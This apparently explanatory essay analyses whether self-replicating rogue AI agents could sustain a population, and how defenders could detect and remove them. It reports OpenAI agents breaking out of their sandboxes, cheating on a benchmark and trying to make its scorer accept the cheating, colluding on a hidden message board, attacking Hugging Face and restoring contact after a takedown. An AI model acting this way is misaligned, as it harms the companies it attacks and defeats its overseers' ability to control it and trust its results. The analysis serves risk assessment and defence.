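Small changes in income can greatly change R, the average number of copies an agent makes in its lifetime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent lives ten days on average, costs $20 a day to run and needs $100 to start a copy. It must earn $30 a day for R to be 1 ($200 for its own costs and $100 for the copy). If it earned $25 a day, a sixth less, it would have only $50 left for copying and R would halve to 0.5. At $40 a day, R would be 2. If income stayed at $30 a day, a rise in prices of about a sixth would also push R well below 1.

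An agent that does honest work also has to compete with the company that sells access to its model. If the agent pays the normal price, its customers could often buy the same work from the company for less. It would need an advantage, such as better instructions or an established reputation, and a new copy would have little reputation. Crime avoids this competition, but the OpenClaw user who worried about open models doubted that cryptocurrency scams could support many agents at the prices companies charged for frontier models.

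Some commenters expected replicators to fill any niche that could support a few of them. Each additional agent would leave less income for the rest, until the average agent earned just enough to replace itself. The population could then last a long time, but it would not grow without limit. Replicators on hijacked devices would have few running costs, so their numbers would depend on how many suitable devices they could reach and keep.

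### Could defenders keep up?

Anthropic argues that replicators could persist because there is no central point at which someone could shut them down. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

Without a central off switch, nobody can remove every instance with one decision. But device makers, internet providers and owners could each remove some instances or block some copies, and together they might bring R below one. Conficker had no working off switch either, and it still declined once it ran short of vulnerable machines. That decline took years, however, so Anthropic could be right that a replicator would be hard to shut down even if its population was shrinking.

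Agents like OpenClaw give defenders more places to intervene, because they depend on hosting, model and payment companies and share a framework that may have flaws. People who think such agents would persist answer that an agent could move to another host, model or currency. That is a good reason to think no single measure would be enough, but several could be effective together. If R started at 2 and each of four measures reduced it by 20%, it would fall to about 0.82, provided that the agents didn't find a way around them.

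Identifying the right agents to remove may be harder. Model companies process tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments) a day, and a rogue agent that makes regular requests looks much like a legitimate one. Suppose that one in 10,000 agents on a hosting service is rogue, and that an automatic check flags 99% of rogue agents and 0.1% of the others. Only about 9% of the flagged agents would be rogue. A company that closed every flagged account would lose about ten legitimate customers for each rogue agent it removed, while investigating each case by hand would be slower.

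Defenders could also make copying harder without identifying rogue agents. The operator of an identity service for AI agents says a cryptocurrency account's age helps show whether to trust it, because an agent can open dozens of accounts in seconds but cannot give them two years of history. Limits on new accounts would affect copies more than established instances, lowering the birth rate, but would also inconvenience people with legitimate new accounts.

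A sceptic in the 2024 debate thought growth would help defenders, since agents that do more work are easier to notice. The sceptic's opponent replied that finding a hidden population would take more than noticing some of its activity. Neither side had measurements of how detection changes with population size, and growth could make detection easier or harder. The case for acting early is stronger, because a small population of similar agents has fewer members to find and fewer heritable differences that might help some survive a purge.

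### The Rogue Replication Timeline and the public record

The Rogue Replication Timeline is a variation on *AI 2027*, a fictional account of rapid AI progress over the next few years. In the Timeline, uncontrolled replication begins in mid-2026, and there are about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026. These dates and the population size can be compared with actual events.

If that population had grown from one instance in June, it would have doubled almost 17 times in five months, or about once every nine days (own calculation). If instances lasted ten days on average, R would have had to be about 1.75. If the population had started from 1,000 instances, it would have needed to double only every 23 days.

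A doubling time of nine days isn't especially fast, since Anthropic expected replicators on household devices to double in a matter of days. The Timeline's starting date is more doubtful, because small models still could not carry out the whole process in October.

There was no public sign of 100,000 rogue instances by early December. In October, Sourbut (2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. At the end of November, Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines about escaped AI into four groups in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*. None of the groups involved a self-sustaining population: they were agents that exploited weaknesses in their containment, badly configured tests, a security problem involving the coding tool Cursor, and a controlled study by Anthropic.

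The lack of sightings does not prove that no such population existed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI capabilities have grown faster than the ability to detect a loss of control. Disclosure can also be slow. OpenAI agents were using an old German-language wiki as a message board by May, but the public learned of it only in September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months, according to Techdirt.

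The longer this delay is, the less the lack of sightings matters. Suppose each rogue instance has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a public report, independently of the others. With 100,000 instances, at least one report would be almost certain. But if reports take three months to appear, those published by early December would cover events only up to early September. A population that doubled every nine days from a single instance in June would have had roughly 1,000 members by then, and there would be about a 37% chance that none of them had led to a published report by early December.

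The public record is therefore good evidence against the Timeline's figure, unless reporting is slow or rogue agents are very good at hiding. It is weak evidence against a population of a few dozen. If agents shared hiding methods, the evidence would be weaker still, because their chances of being detected would no longer be independent.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

The best-documented incident of 2026 was an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days. It involved many more than a few dozen agents, but it was not a case of rogue replication. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how the agents had coordinated. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI.

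According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had placed them in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from each other and from outside systems. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in ExploitGym, a security benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which 700 agents took part. Techdirt quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as saying that the main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

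Sourbut uses the incident to distinguish types of rogue activity. The agents broke out of the limits OpenAI had set and broke into systems they had no permission to use. Sourbut treats full escape as a separate step that has not yet happened. An agent can break out and attack other companies while it still runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can switch it off. After a full escape, it would run somewhere beyond the developer's control.

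Even a full escape would not be enough to establish a population. The escaped agent would have to make viable copies, and those copies would have to make more than one each on average. OpenAI had started the 1,200 agents to do its tasks, and they found one another afterwards, so they were not descendants of one founder. The group that attacked Hugging Face grew because agents that were already running joined it. Under Crawley and Tanaka's definition, this would be growth through recruitment, but it is not evidence that R was above zero. If OpenAI had stopped starting agents and shut down the ones already running, the group would have ended.

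According to the security company CovertSwarm, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, deleted their messages and rebuilt the service they had used. Within days, the agents had found another way to communicate. This recovery of communication does not show that a population would persist, since the agents presumably remained available only because OpenAI was still running its tests.

The incident weakens one argument against rogue replication. The OpenClaw user who expected trouble from open models thought the risk from frontier models was low because they were passive and kept asking for permission. OpenAI's agents often acted without permission. CovertSwarm describes one that recognised an outside system was off limits and carried on anyway, partly because other agents were already attacking it. But the agents were trying to complete tasks, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they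 were trying to survive or spread. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will break rules to achieve a goal than that they will make replication their goal.

Hundreds of agents organised themselves without being told to, which makes it more plausible that escaped agents would work together if they could find each other. But these agents had the advantage of a shared service inside one company. Agents scattered across the internet would have to find their own meeting place, and if they all used the same one, defenders could watch it or shut it down.

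The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents, including one with a Claude agent, at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. In the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. These judgements concern how serious it is for agents to act against real systems without permission, and one can accept them without believing that a self-sustaining population exists or soon will.

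### Persistence and harm

The Hugging Face attack did its damage without a self-sustaining population. The Morris worm of November 1988 did copy itself, but its outbreak was also brief. According to *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026), it infected about 6,000 computers within a day, roughly a tenth of the internet. University and defence computers crashed, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days. Conficker lasted far longer, but its operators made little use of the machines it infected.

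The harm agents could do depends on their abilities and access, as well as on how many there are and how long they last. According to a September 2025 study described by Live Science, an agent's goals, autonomy and access to tools matter far more to the danger than whether it can start another copy. A participant in the 2024 debate worried about AIs inside the companies that develop them. These AIs might have broad access to company systems and few controls, so they could cause serious problems even if they would not survive long on their own outside.

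Several experts think criminals who use AI agents are the more immediate danger. Watkins told Live Science that self-replication was probably less urgent than familiar problems such as ransomware and stolen passwords. This judgement about priorities could be right even if all four premises were true, because a criminal who keeps launching agents doesn't need them to replicate. But a criminal who loses control of self-copying agents could start a rogue population.

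If weak agents did persist, the most likely harms would be scams, spam, phishing and the use of other people's computers. Writers who expect OpenClaw-like agents to spread generally compare these harms to those of computer viruses, which are costly but do not threaten civilisation. One commenter was more optimistic, expecting most self-supporting agents to earn money through honest trade, since fraud and theft make up a small part of the economy. That may be true of the average agent, but agents that defenders try to remove would find it harder to earn money honestly, because they would have to hide from the people they worked for.

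Others thought an early outbreak of incompetent replicators might be useful, because it would alert the public and give defenders practice. One of them suggested it might be better not to have good defences at first. Another commenter objected that a warning would lose its value if people believed somebody had chosen not to prevent the outbreak. The practice would also be less useful if defenders learned to stop simple agents and later faced ones that worked differently.

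A small population that does little harm can become more dangerous without growing. An agent that keeps its instructions in text files can switch to a better model, and so can its copies. A hundred agents that survive on petty fraud for two years might end up with abilities that none had at the start. In that case, removing them while they were still weak would have been worthwhile, even if the harm they had done by then did not justify the effort.
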